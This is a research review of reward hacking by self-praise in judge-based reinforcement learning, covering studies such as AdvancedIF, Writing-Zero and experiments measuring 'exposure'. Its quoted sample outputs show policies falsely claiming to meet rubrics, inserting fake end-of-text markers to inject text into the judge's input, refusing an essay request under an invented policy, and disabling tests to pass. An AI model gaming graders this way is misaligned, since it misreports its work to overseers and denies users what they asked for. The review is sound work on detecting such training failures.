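In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick to follow prompts that contain many requirements at once, such as a tone, a length and a list of things to leave out. The judge, also a Llama 4 Maverick model, received a rubric of yes-or-no questions, ruled on each one, and then stated whether the answer passed all of them. The model being trained earned a reward of 1 if its answer satisfied every requirement and 0 otherwise.

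Early in the experiments, the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" He et al. concluded that these lines misled the judge into giving undeserved high rewards.

The all-or-nothing reward may have favoured such sweeping claims. The policy received no reward if it failed even one criterion, so a sentence vouching for all the requirements together could earn the full point. If each criterion had earned a fraction of the reward, persuading the judge to accept one more would have raised the score only slightly. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

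One of their sample answers responds to a prompt for an invitation to a four-year-old's dragon party, written in a dragon's voice and using only five exclamation marks. The judge in this run was the original Maverick model, with no further training in grading. The policy wrote an invitation with 14 exclamation marks, followed by a line that began "Total of 5 exclamation points used". It then explained which marks it had removed and rewrote the invitation several times, introducing one version as "Revised to meet 5 exclamation points".

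In another run, He and colleagues used a judge they had trained on human gradings. Its agreement with human graders was 0.728 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.515 for the original model. In this example, the policy trained with this judge wrote the invitation once and no longer added a false count or any other comment, but it still made the mistake of using ten exclamation marks.

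Another prompt asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. In a run whose rubrics had no criterion against self-evaluation, the policy followed each joke with a note in brackets listing the requirements the joke met. It then told the user that about half of the jokes discussed fruit and vegetables, although four of the five did, and printed the whole set again, with the notes, until it ran out of space. In a run with that criterion added, the policy wrote only the jokes. All five mentioned fruit or vegetables, so this answer also missed the requirement, but it did not claim to have met it.

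He et al. show that the behaviour occurred and that they thought it serious enough to change the rubrics. They give no count of the affected answers, so the share could have been small or large.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, measured how much space this kind of text took up in creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They had seen trained models append long justifications of how a text met the user's requirements, even when it did not. To compare two kinds of reward, they trained the model Qwen3-32B-Base twice:

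- **With a scalar reward model.** This network, which outputs only a number, had learned from about 200,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and GRPO turned its scores into updates.
- **With a pairwise generative judge.** This judge wrote out principles and a critique before scoring two answers. Software picked one answer from each group at random as a reference. Answers that beat the reference earned +1, and the others earned −1.

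Jia and colleagues then measured the average length of the answers and of the "redundant explanations" in them, which cover both self-justification and praise. For comparison, they included a writing model that had been trained to imitate example answers but had not yet gone through this reinforcement learning.

| Model | Average length of answer | Average length of redundant explanation | Share of answer |
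|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Trained with the pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Trained by imitation | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

Justification or praise made up more than a fifth of the average answer from the scalar-reward run. The imitation-trained model also produced some, so a policy can do this before a judge starts to reward it. The table does not show how much it increased during reinforcement learning, because the two reinforcement-learning runs began from a different model.

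The comparison cannot show that the scalar reward model alone caused the difference, because the training algorithm changed too. Some answers from the scalar-reward run also turned into gibberish, yet the model scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, higher than any other model in the comparison. On the researchers' own test set, where scores agreed well with human judgements, it scored 2.83, compared with 3.84 for the model trained with the pairwise judge.

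The reward model that encouraged more self-justification was also more accurate than the pairwise judge, picking the preferred text in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs compared with 57.5%. Those pairs came from existing data, so they would have contained few of the tricks that a policy might develop during training. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that led to longer self-justifications.

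### Claims of meeting the rubric in science answers

The run by Wang, Shi and colleagues provides the most detailed measurements. Its prompts came from RubricHub Science, a collection of scientific and technical questions, each with its own rubric. The policy was a small Qwen2.5 model, and the judge was Qwen3-32B, which judged answers against the rubric without giving reasons.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers prepared the policy in one of two ways. Both used a larger Qwen2.5 model as a teacher and gave the rubric to the teacher but not to the policy.

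In the first version, the teacher wrote complete answers and the policy learned to imitate them. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge.

After the imitation start, the policy increasingly described its answers instead of completing them. One task was to derive a partition function, a sum over all possible arrangements of a physical system that is used to calculate how likely each one is. The task allowed only arrangements with a minimum separation. At step 600, the policy wrote that it had presented the count of arrangements, the partition function and the final distribution, but it left out the derivation. It added that the argument was factual, each section was clearly labelled and the response "meets the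 rubric criteria". The judge gave the answer a perfect score of 1.000.

The same answer contained the claim that it was at least 7,000 words long. This was almost certainly false, because 7,000 words of English would take up more than the 8,192 tokens that the judge could read at once under the default settings.

The policy that began with on-policy distillation answered the same prompt with formulas. It wrote the partition function as

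Z = Σ exp(−β Σ nᵢεᵢ)

where εᵢ is the energy of position i, nᵢ records whether anything occupies it, and β depends on temperature. The policy restricted the sum to arrangements in which neighbouring occupied positions were more than a distance D apart, and it gave the probability of an arrangement with energy E as exp(−βE) ÷ Z. The judge awarded this answer only 0.648. If the two answers had been in the same GRPO group, training would have favoured the one without the derivation.

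To measure how common such claims were, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched the answers for keywords and phrases. The search flagged explicit references to a rubric and statements about the answer's own correctness, structure, length or numerical requirements. These became steadily more common after the imitation start, and at step 600 the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers.

The same judge then regraded the flagged answers under new instructions. It was not to give credit just because an answer claimed to be correct or compliant, and it had to quote the text that supported each content criterion it marked as met. Software removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. Answers that the search had not flagged kept their original scores.

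| Measurement at step 600 | Imitation start | On-policy distillation start |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score before regrading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The judge caused most of the fall after the imitation start, lowering the average to 0.422 before the software checked any quotations. Only flagged answers could lose points, so those answers lost about 0.57 on average. The model that had given them high marks could therefore detect, once instructed, that much of the required content was missing.

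The search flagged only 1.7% of the other run's answers, so regrading could have lowered its average score by at most about 0.017, however bad the rest were. The fall from 0.894 to 0.889 confirms that the run's score did not depend on the claims the search could detect, but it does not show that the other 98.3% of answers would have kept their scores under the stricter instructions.

A separate evaluation did apply strict grading to every answer. GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 500 prompts held out of training and also had to find supporting text. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 0.815 after the imitation start and 0.829 after on-policy distillation. The 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 0.682 and 0.735. The distillation start was better at both sizes, but by much less than the gap between 0.404 and 0.889. The evaluations used different judges and prompts, and possibly answers from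 different points in training, so 0.404 describes one set of answers at step 600 and not the general quality of policies trained this way.

### What the flagged answers prove

A keyword search matches only wording, so it would flag a complete derivation that ended with "this derivation is correct" and miss the same claim in unfamiliar words. The share of answers that made empty claims could therefore be above or below 75.2%. The large fall in score makes it unlikely that most of the flagged answers were sound, since a sound answer should have contained text for the judge to quote.

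The regrading also made two changes at once, requiring the judge to ignore claims about the answer and to find a quotation for each content criterion. The quotation requirement might have made the judge stricter with any answer, including one without self-advocacy. A cleaner test would delete the claims and grade what remained with the original instructions. Any drop in the score would then be due to the missing claims, while a score that stayed high would mean the judge had been giving credit for something else, such as the mention of the right topics.

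Another run by the same researchers makes that second possibility hard to dismiss. They asked the teacher for a complete answer based on the rubric but did not tell it to maximise the score. The policy again began by imitating the teacher's answers, but during reinforcement learning it increasingly wrote instructions for producing an answer.

One question asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, the rearranging of pieces of files so that a disk can read them faster. The policy responded with a list of tasks. It called for a quantitative example of wear on the drive but did not work one out. Its last item began "Provide a final answer that clearly states that defragmentation is unnecessary". The judge gave the response 30 points out of 30.

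The researchers counted these outlines by flagging answers with at least five bullet points that opened with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". They note that this rule also catches legitimate how-to advice. By step 896, the rule flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

An outline can get credit without vouching for itself, because the judge marks required content as present when the outline only names it. The partition-function answer combined this with self-praise. The judge's main weakness may have been that it accepted any mention of a topic as coverage, with "the derivation is complete" as only one way to exploit this. Self-advocacy clearly became common in the first run, but it is uncertain how much of the lost 0.43 came from self-advocacy alone.

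### A refusal followed by praise

Liu, Yu and colleagues report a stranger form of self-praise in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They asked whether judges that reason before grading are better for training than judges that score immediately. Their gold judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to grade from about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges learned only to reproduce the scores, while the reasoning judges also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

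Each of these smaller judges then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Both the training judge and the gold judge graded the trained policies on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but their gold scores rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although the fall generally came later with larger judges.

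With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising along with the training score, so the runs looked successful by those scores alone. The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that.

The answers themselves were useless. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. After 1,100 steps, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote the following, in this order:

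1. It refused, claiming that the platform's policy did not allow it to write essays or any other text.
2. It added a line that falsely marked the end of its response.
3. It reviewed the refusal: "This response correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives."
4. It invented a policy that prohibited essays, personal development plans and answers about which habits to change.
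5. It repeated many times that the request violated this policy, and again praised the refusal.

The gold judge gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from this policy and found the same strategy throughout. In preliminary experiments, they had already seen policies write text aimed at the judge, so the judge prompt included a warning to give a very poor grade to any answer crafted to achieve a high score, but the policy still earned high scores.

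Self-praise was one of several elements in the answer. The false ending is a form of prompt injection because it makes the review below it look like part of the grading material. The invented policy changes what a good answer would be. If essays were forbidden, refusing to write one would be correct, and the review would be accurate. Without the policy, the review would contradict the user's request, which the judge could see. The praise may therefore have added little by itself. Removing one element at a time and regrading the answer would show how much each contributed.

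Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, with win rates as the rewards. This policy also learned to combine several tricks. It inserted false end-of-text markers, repeatedly claimed that its response was good, and restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, tended to accept those requirements and mark down the competing answer for ignoring them.

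The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter scoring judge won about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Why the gold score did not reveal the problem

A gold score can expose reward hacking only if the gold judge does not make the same mistakes as the training judge. Here, the reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have learned to accept the same bad arguments. A policy that learned to persuade one of them would then probably persuade the gold judge too.

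Another experiment supports this explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, the policies trained with these judges again earned high training scores but low gold scores. But copying cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled even though it had played no part in the training.

The inspected answers came from policies trained with reasoning judges, so the falling gold scores in the other runs are not evidence of self-praise. In the reasoning-judge runs, the strategy could be detected only by reading the answers, not from the gold score.

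### How common the behaviour is

These reports do not establish how often training with a judge leads to self-praise. Researchers are more likely to describe a run in which they noticed something strange, and the reports are not fully independent, since three of the four came from work at Meta and two of those three share authors. He et al. saw the behaviour in early experiments and changed the rubrics, so their finished model shows little sign of it. Other developers may have made similar fixes without publishing them, so some cases could be missing.

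Mahmoud and colleagues examined training runs for judge errors of any kind. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had newly credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. The cases came from four runs on medical and science prompts, with a weaker and a stronger judge for each subject. A language model described each error's cause in one sentence, and the researchers grouped the descriptions.

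| What the training judge did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion | 36.0% |
| Treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea or general topic in place of the specific point | 29.4% |

Self-praise is not one of the groups, and the proportions changed little during training. A policy that gradually learned to praise itself might have shifted them, perhaps towards the second group.

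This is only weak evidence that self-praise was absent. The model that described the errors received the rubric and the judges' explanations, but not the policy's answer, so its descriptions could reflect self-praise only if a judge had mentioned it. The groups also describe how the judge misapplied a criterion, not which words in the answer caused the mistake. Suppose a criterion required two causes of a disease, and an answer named one and added "both causes are covered above". The error would belong in the first group whether or not the added sentence had affected the judge's decision.

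The difference between these runs and Wang, Shi and colleagues' science run may still be real. Both used small Qwen2.5 policies and rubrics from RubricHub, but Mahmoud and colleagues used different judges and started reinforcement learning directly from a released model, without first training it to imitate answers from a teacher that could see the rubric.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, one of which produced a policy that exploited the judge. Su combined four starting models with four mixtures of rewards to study when models should decline to answer, and was not looking for reward hacking. That policy was Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 if it judged them to match.

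About 400 steps into training, this policy's scores suddenly rose. Su tested the final model on 150 questions from SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its answers, up from 5.3% before training. Only 6.7% of the answers contained the correct answer or its main words, slightly down from 8.0%. When GPT-4o graded the same answers five more times, its acceptance rate varied by only about 2 points, so random variation in the grading cannot explain the rise.

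The policy had learned a style of presentation. On HotpotQA questions, 59% of its answers had headings and 55% had a section of invented background called "Key context". When Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the untrained model's SimpleQA answers without changing their conclusions, their acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Some of the effect may not come from self-advocacy, since formatting alone could account for part of it and the invented background may account for some of the rest.

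One run in 16 is not a good estimate of how often policies exploit judges. Four of the runs trained only on mathematics, with rewards that did not depend on a judge, so the rate among runs that used a judge is one in 12. Eight of those 12 mixed the judge's verdicts with mathematics rewards. The judge was the only source of reward in the other four, including the affected run.

In other published runs, models exploited the reward without praising their own answers. In mathematics, *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies appended a problem they had already solved to an answer that failed the assigned task. The judge graded the added problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on test questions fell to nearly zero. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, policies split simple operations into many small ones. Under another version of the reward, they put the whole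 solution into a single step to score one out of one.

Policies trained on writing tasks have learned different exploits. The policy in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length, and its reward model favoured sophisticated-sounding words. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that emerged during training on creative writing, including stories that continued long after their natural ending and dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself. Jia and colleagues found self-justification in the same kind of task, so the task does not determine which exploit a policy will learn.

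A policy may be able to get wrong answers accepted without any visible trick. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, judges from three model families accepted 55% of the plausible wrong answers even when all of them had to agree. If a policy can already write convincing mistakes, praising its own answers might add very little.

Sorting runs by exploit also makes the categories look more separate than they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues observe that reward hacking in real rubric-based training is often subtle and involves several of the judge's biases at once. The kindergarten answer was both self-justifying and much too long, and the refusal strategy combined self-praise with prompt injection. A researcher who assigned each run to a single category could label the first "excessive length" and the second "injection", and so miss the self-advocacy in both.

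Self-praise has appeared in instruction following, creative writing, science questions and general chat, but nobody has measured what share of judge-trained policies learn it. In an affected run, most or all of the answers can contain it. Many developers could look for it with little effort by searching the answers they saved at different points in training, as Wang, Shi and colleagues did. But the phrases to search for depend on what a policy has learned to write. A search for mentions of a rubric would find "meets the rubric criteria" but miss "correctly refused the task", so someone would still have to read a sample of the answers.

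## Why training finds this behaviour in some runs and not in others

Training can teach a policy to vouch for its answers only if the policy sometimes writes such a claim and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

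Suppose each step produces 256 answers, 1% of them make the claim, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9, or about 2.3 rewarded claims per step. If only 0.1% of the answers make the claim, exposure is 0.23, or about one rewarded claim every four steps. At constant rates, a 300-step run would reward the claim about 690 times in the first case and 69 times in the second. Testing the judge alone would not reveal this difference, because the judge is the same in both cases.

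### A test with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They chose 14 patterns that are known to fool some judges and that take the place of a real answer, ranging from a single brace to an unsupported claim of correctness.

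The untrained policy almost never produced these patterns, which dominated only 19 of its 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore introduced them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy, so how often the policy wrote a pattern did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

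The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. In 33 of them the policy had learned the planted patterns, and the other three were controls. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that were wrong, contained the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, none of them controls. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 runs it led on neither measure but still had the highest product of the two.

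A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was accurate, and more so than the model its developers built it from, but it often accepted a lone brace as an answer. The original model did so on only 13% of problems. On hard problems, policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in all three runs and the original model in only one.

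Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve to the first exploits in the main runs:

onset step ≈ 281 ÷ exposure^1.03

With the exposure of 2.3 from the example, onset would come at about step 120. With 0.23 it would come at about step 1,280, though this extends the curve far beyond the 300-step runs it is based on. In the main runs, the models exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. That figure is not a general safety limit, because a larger batch raises the number of rewarded claims per step but not their share of the update.

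### The patterns that assert correctness

Several of the 14 patterns are forms of self-advocacy. One, which Lyu and colleagues call "answer explanation", reads, "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", but no theorems follow. Another, an "adversarial prefix", also claims that some analysis was done: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The judge Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted the first on 90% of problems and the second on 61%, although it had the right answer for comparison.

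In a further set of runs, the researchers planted only two patterns per run, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Four of these runs used the same judge and included at least one of the two claims. The other pattern in the table is prompt injection, in the form of a fake system notice ordering the judge to accept.

| Run | Pattern | Share of answers before training | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploitation began |
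|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algorithms claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Theorems claim | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| 2 | Algorithms claim | 2.16% | 61% | 3.37 | Step 50 |
| 2 | Theorems claim | 0.39% | 90% | 0.89 | Step 70 |
| 3 | Theorems claim | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| 3 | System notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |
| 4 | Theorems claim | 1.59% | 90% | 3.66 | Step 50 |
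| 4 | System notice | 2.02% | 30% | 1.55 | Never |

In runs 1 and 2, the policy first exploited the claim it wrote more often, even though the other claim was more likely to convince the judge. In runs 3 and 4, the policy wrote the fake notice more often but came to exploit the theorems claim, which the judge accepted at three times the rate.

The first exploit also may not last. In run 2, the theorems claim had replaced the algorithms claim by step 300. Once most answers in a group contain the algorithms claim, the average reward approaches that claim's acceptance rate, so answers containing it no longer get much of an advantage. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then replace the algorithms claim, provided the policy still writes that pattern occasionally. In run 1, the theorems claim had disappeared from the policy's answers before this could happen. The habit that developers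 find in a finished policy may therefore differ from the one that appeared first in training.

These experiments used one small policy and answers that contained little besides the pattern. When a policy adds a claim to a real attempt, the acceptance rate overstates the claim's effect, because the judge would have accepted some of those answers anyway. In the "correct code" experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 36.5% of wrong C++ programs with the comment and 20.7% without it. If 1% of the 256 answers in each step were wrong programs with that comment, the judge would accept 0.93 of them on average, but only 0.40 because of the comment.

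### Why hard prompts matter

Under GRPO, a reward counts for more when it is rare. If a judge that only accepts or rejects accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer receives:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

The value is about 2.5 for a single accepted answer and 0.5 for each of six accepted answers. On a prompt where every honest attempt fails, an answer with a false claim that fools the judge may be the only one that training reinforces.

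Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns and in none of the 12 on easy problems. The judges were equally lenient on both sets early in training, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns. The difference was in the value of each acceptance, which was about 2.6 times as high on the hard set.

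Rejected claims matter too, because they receive negative advantages. A claim that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of roughly

(0.61 − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

If the judge accepts 21% of all answers, this comes to about +1.0, so training favours the claim. If it accepts 64%, the result is slightly negative, and the policy does better by attempting the problem. This helps explain why some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not spread. However, the two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

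By the same reasoning, all-or-nothing rubric rewards like the one He and colleagues used carry an added risk. Few honest answers meet every requirement of a demanding prompt, so a claim that fools the judge could earn a large advantage.

The order of the prompts can have a similar effect. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems whose tests the policy could cheat. When easy problems came first, cheating took over earlier than under many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the difficult problems late in training, and that correct programs for those problems are too rare to compete much with cheating.

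### Training with a built-in bonus for self-praise

In an ordinary run, researchers don't know exactly how much the judge pays for a claim. Wang, Hao and colleagues set the payment themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from HealthBench or on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with detailed instructions. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second looked only for a chosen trait:

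reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the trait

The trait was self-praise in some runs and, in others, a warm tone, a fixed three-part layout, or particular wording, such as a closing "feel free" to ask more. The researchers used the rubric score as the gold score, so they could see when the policy began to increase its bonus while getting worse at the task.

They dated the onset by the growing gap between the reward and the rubric score and by the spread of the trait among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the training step that came up most often.

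| Trait with the bonus | Prompts | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular wording | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular wording | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

In two other runs, one with a bonus for warm tone on VerInstruct and one with a bonus for a fixed layout on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bonus.

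The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer in the first 60 steps has the trait, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if 10% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of successful ones did. Self-praise was therefore more common in unsuccessful answers early in both runs. The bonus still raised the reward of answers with self-praise, but their low rubric scores cancelled part of the gain. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that policies take longer to discover a trait that tends to appear in poor answers.

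The pattern is clear, but it rests on six runs, and the frequency of the trait could also explain it. An odds ratio does not measure how common a trait is. It would be about the same if self-praise appeared in 10% of failures and 5.6% of successes or in 1% and 0.5%, although the policy would receive the bonus roughly ten times as often in the first case. If the policy seldom praised itself at the start, that alone could have delayed the onset. The researchers suggest rarity as the reason two of the bonuses went unexploited.

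Qwen3-4B wrote self-praise readily when asked, but it took more than 450 steps to adopt the habit during training. Once the behaviour began, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every affected run except the one with the fixed layout. A developer who inspected a self-praise run at step 400 and found nothing wrong could have had a badly affected policy by step 600.

The behaviour started earlier in training when the bonus was larger. For particular wording on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Wang, Hao and colleagues did not report the same comparison for self-praise. If a real judge gives only slight credit for self-praise, a much longer run might be needed to produce the habit.

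### What the bonus cost

The policies trained with a bonus for self-praise also declined the most in task performance. The next table shows HealthBench scores for policies trained on medical prompts and IFBench scores for those trained on VerInstruct. IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Bonus during training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.8 | 31.7 |
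| No bonus | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Particular wording | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Warm tone | 43.2 | not applicable |
| Fixed layout | not applicable | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Policies trained with the self-praise bonus scored 11.3 points lower on HealthBench and 9.6 points lower on IFBench than those trained without a bonus. Both policies ended up worse than the model they started from. Their scores on WritingBench also fell, from 4.1 to 3.3 after medical training and from 4.4 to 3.9 after VerInstruct.

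On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests, the self-praise bonus lowered the score from 10.6 to 8.5 after medical training but raised it from 8.5 to 10.5 after VerInstruct training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that in cases like this the policy's new behaviour misled the model that grades the benchmark. Chance could also be responsible, since even VerInstruct training with no bonus moved the score by almost two points.

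Because the researchers built the bonus into the reward, their results show how a policy responds to a judge that rewards self-praise. They are not evidence that ordinary judges reward it, let alone with a bonus worth half of a full rubric score.

### Where the first claims come from

A policy has to write a claim before a judge can reward it. In the control runs by Lyu and colleagues, which had no planted patterns, exploitation had not begun after 300 steps. But a short claim at the end of a genuine answer is probably more common than an answer that is only a claim. In the creative-writing experiments by Jia and colleagues, justification and praise already took up a tenth of the average answer from a model trained only by imitation.

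A policy can learn a habit from imitation data even when very few of the examples show it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, demonstrated this with cheating on an arithmetic puzzle. The policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could also edit the test that checked the result. The researchers collected about 16,000 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Filtering by the test could not remove them, just as filtering by a judge's score would keep any self-advocacy that the judge rewards.

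When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. They then had the other six imitate the examples before reinforcement learning. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, then cheated on more than 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

The examples also seem to have determined how the model cheated. After imitating them, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost exclusively by disabling the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without examples, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

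In a separate test with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share that showed cheating. Three small models generally began to cheat later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. Lyu and colleagues also found more exploitation when patterns were planted at higher rates, though chance could still explain that trend. Of 112 combinations of run and pattern at each rate, policies exploited the pattern in none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. Neither experiment measured how self-praise passes from a teacher's full answers to a student.

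Wang, Shi and colleagues propose this route for the science run in which three quarters of the policy's answers came to contain claims about themselves. That policy had first imitated answers from a teacher instructed to "maximize the total score". The researchers conjecture that some of the teacher's answers contained claims in their own favour alongside real content, that the policy learned to do the same, and that the judge then rewarded the claims even without the content.

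The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it directly or report how many of the teacher's answers contained such claims. The teacher's instructions also prohibited mentioning the rubric or scoring, yet the policy later wrote that its answer "meets the rubric criteria". The teacher may have disobeyed, or the policy may have learned milder claims, such as "this derivation is complete", and begun to mention the rubric only during reinforcement learning.

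The two comparison runs are consistent with the conjecture but do not settle it. Without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy learned to write outlines instead of claims of compliance, which suggests that the teacher's instructions affect which exploit develops. But this teacher was told to write complete answers, so the outlines also suggest that reinforcement learning can spread a habit that the instructions did not encourage. Self-advocacy stayed rare in the run that began with on-policy distillation. That policy never copied a complete answer from the teacher, which could explain the difference, but its training method also differed in other ways. A more direct test would be to delete every self-advocating sentence from the teacher's answers, repeat the training and see whether the claims still appear.

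### Differences between similar runs

Even a precise measurement of exposure would not be enough to predict when a policy starts to exploit a judge. In Deng and colleagues' programming runs, a successful cheat always earned full reward, so the starting rate of cheating roughly measures exposure. But some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where they cheated in half of their answers. Exposure may therefore be better for predicting which pattern comes first within a run than for comparing the timing of different runs.

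Results differ between runs partly because of the number of answers sampled per prompt. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers could make the takeover happen earlier. If a policy makes a claim in 1% of its answers, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of including at least one answer with the claim, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. Chance also matters. When the researchers used five real runs to predict the median takeover step of five more with identical settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average.

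Model families also differ in how readily a habit spreads between prompts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit between problems, whereas GPT-OSS models carry it over much more readily after fine-tuning. Self-advocacy may spread more easily than a programming exploit, because "this meets all the requirements" fits almost any prompt, but these experiments did not test this.

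A behaviour that disappears after a change of judge may have disappeared by chance. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su reports that the question-answering exploit never returned after a simpler judge replaced the original, whatever the model, data or prompt. The simpler judge may have been harder to fool, but only one of the 12 original runs with a judge had developed the exploit. At that rate, another 12 runs with the original judge would have had about a one-in-three chance of showing no exploit.

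## Whether judges that write out their reasons absorb the claims

A policy will keep claiming that its answers are correct only while the judge gives credit for the claim. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' science run, the judge was instructed not to explain its rulings, and it gave full marks to an answer that merely claimed to meet the rubric. A judge that has to write out its reasons might detect the missing content, but it might also copy the claim into its reasons.

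Absorption means that a judge's rationale presents an answer's claim about itself as fact. Suppose an answer about neck pain ends with "All the warning signs are covered" but lists none. A judge has absorbed the claim if it writes "The response covers all the warning signs", whereas one that writes "The response says it covers the warning signs but lists none" has mentioned the claim and rejected it.

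### Three steps that can come apart

Absorption earns the policy a reward only if three things happen, each of which needs its own test: the judge repeats the claim in its rationale, counts it in the answer's favour, and reaches a verdict that depends on it.

| Step | Test | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The judge repeats the claim | Compare its rationales for the same answer with and without the claim | It may describe a good answer in the same words anyway |
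| The judge counts the claim as evidence | Delete the repeated sentence from the rationale and ask a reader which verdict the rest supports | The other reasons may be enough without it |
| The verdict depends on the claim | Delete the claim from the answer and judge again, several times | Verdicts vary by chance, and the answer is now shorter |

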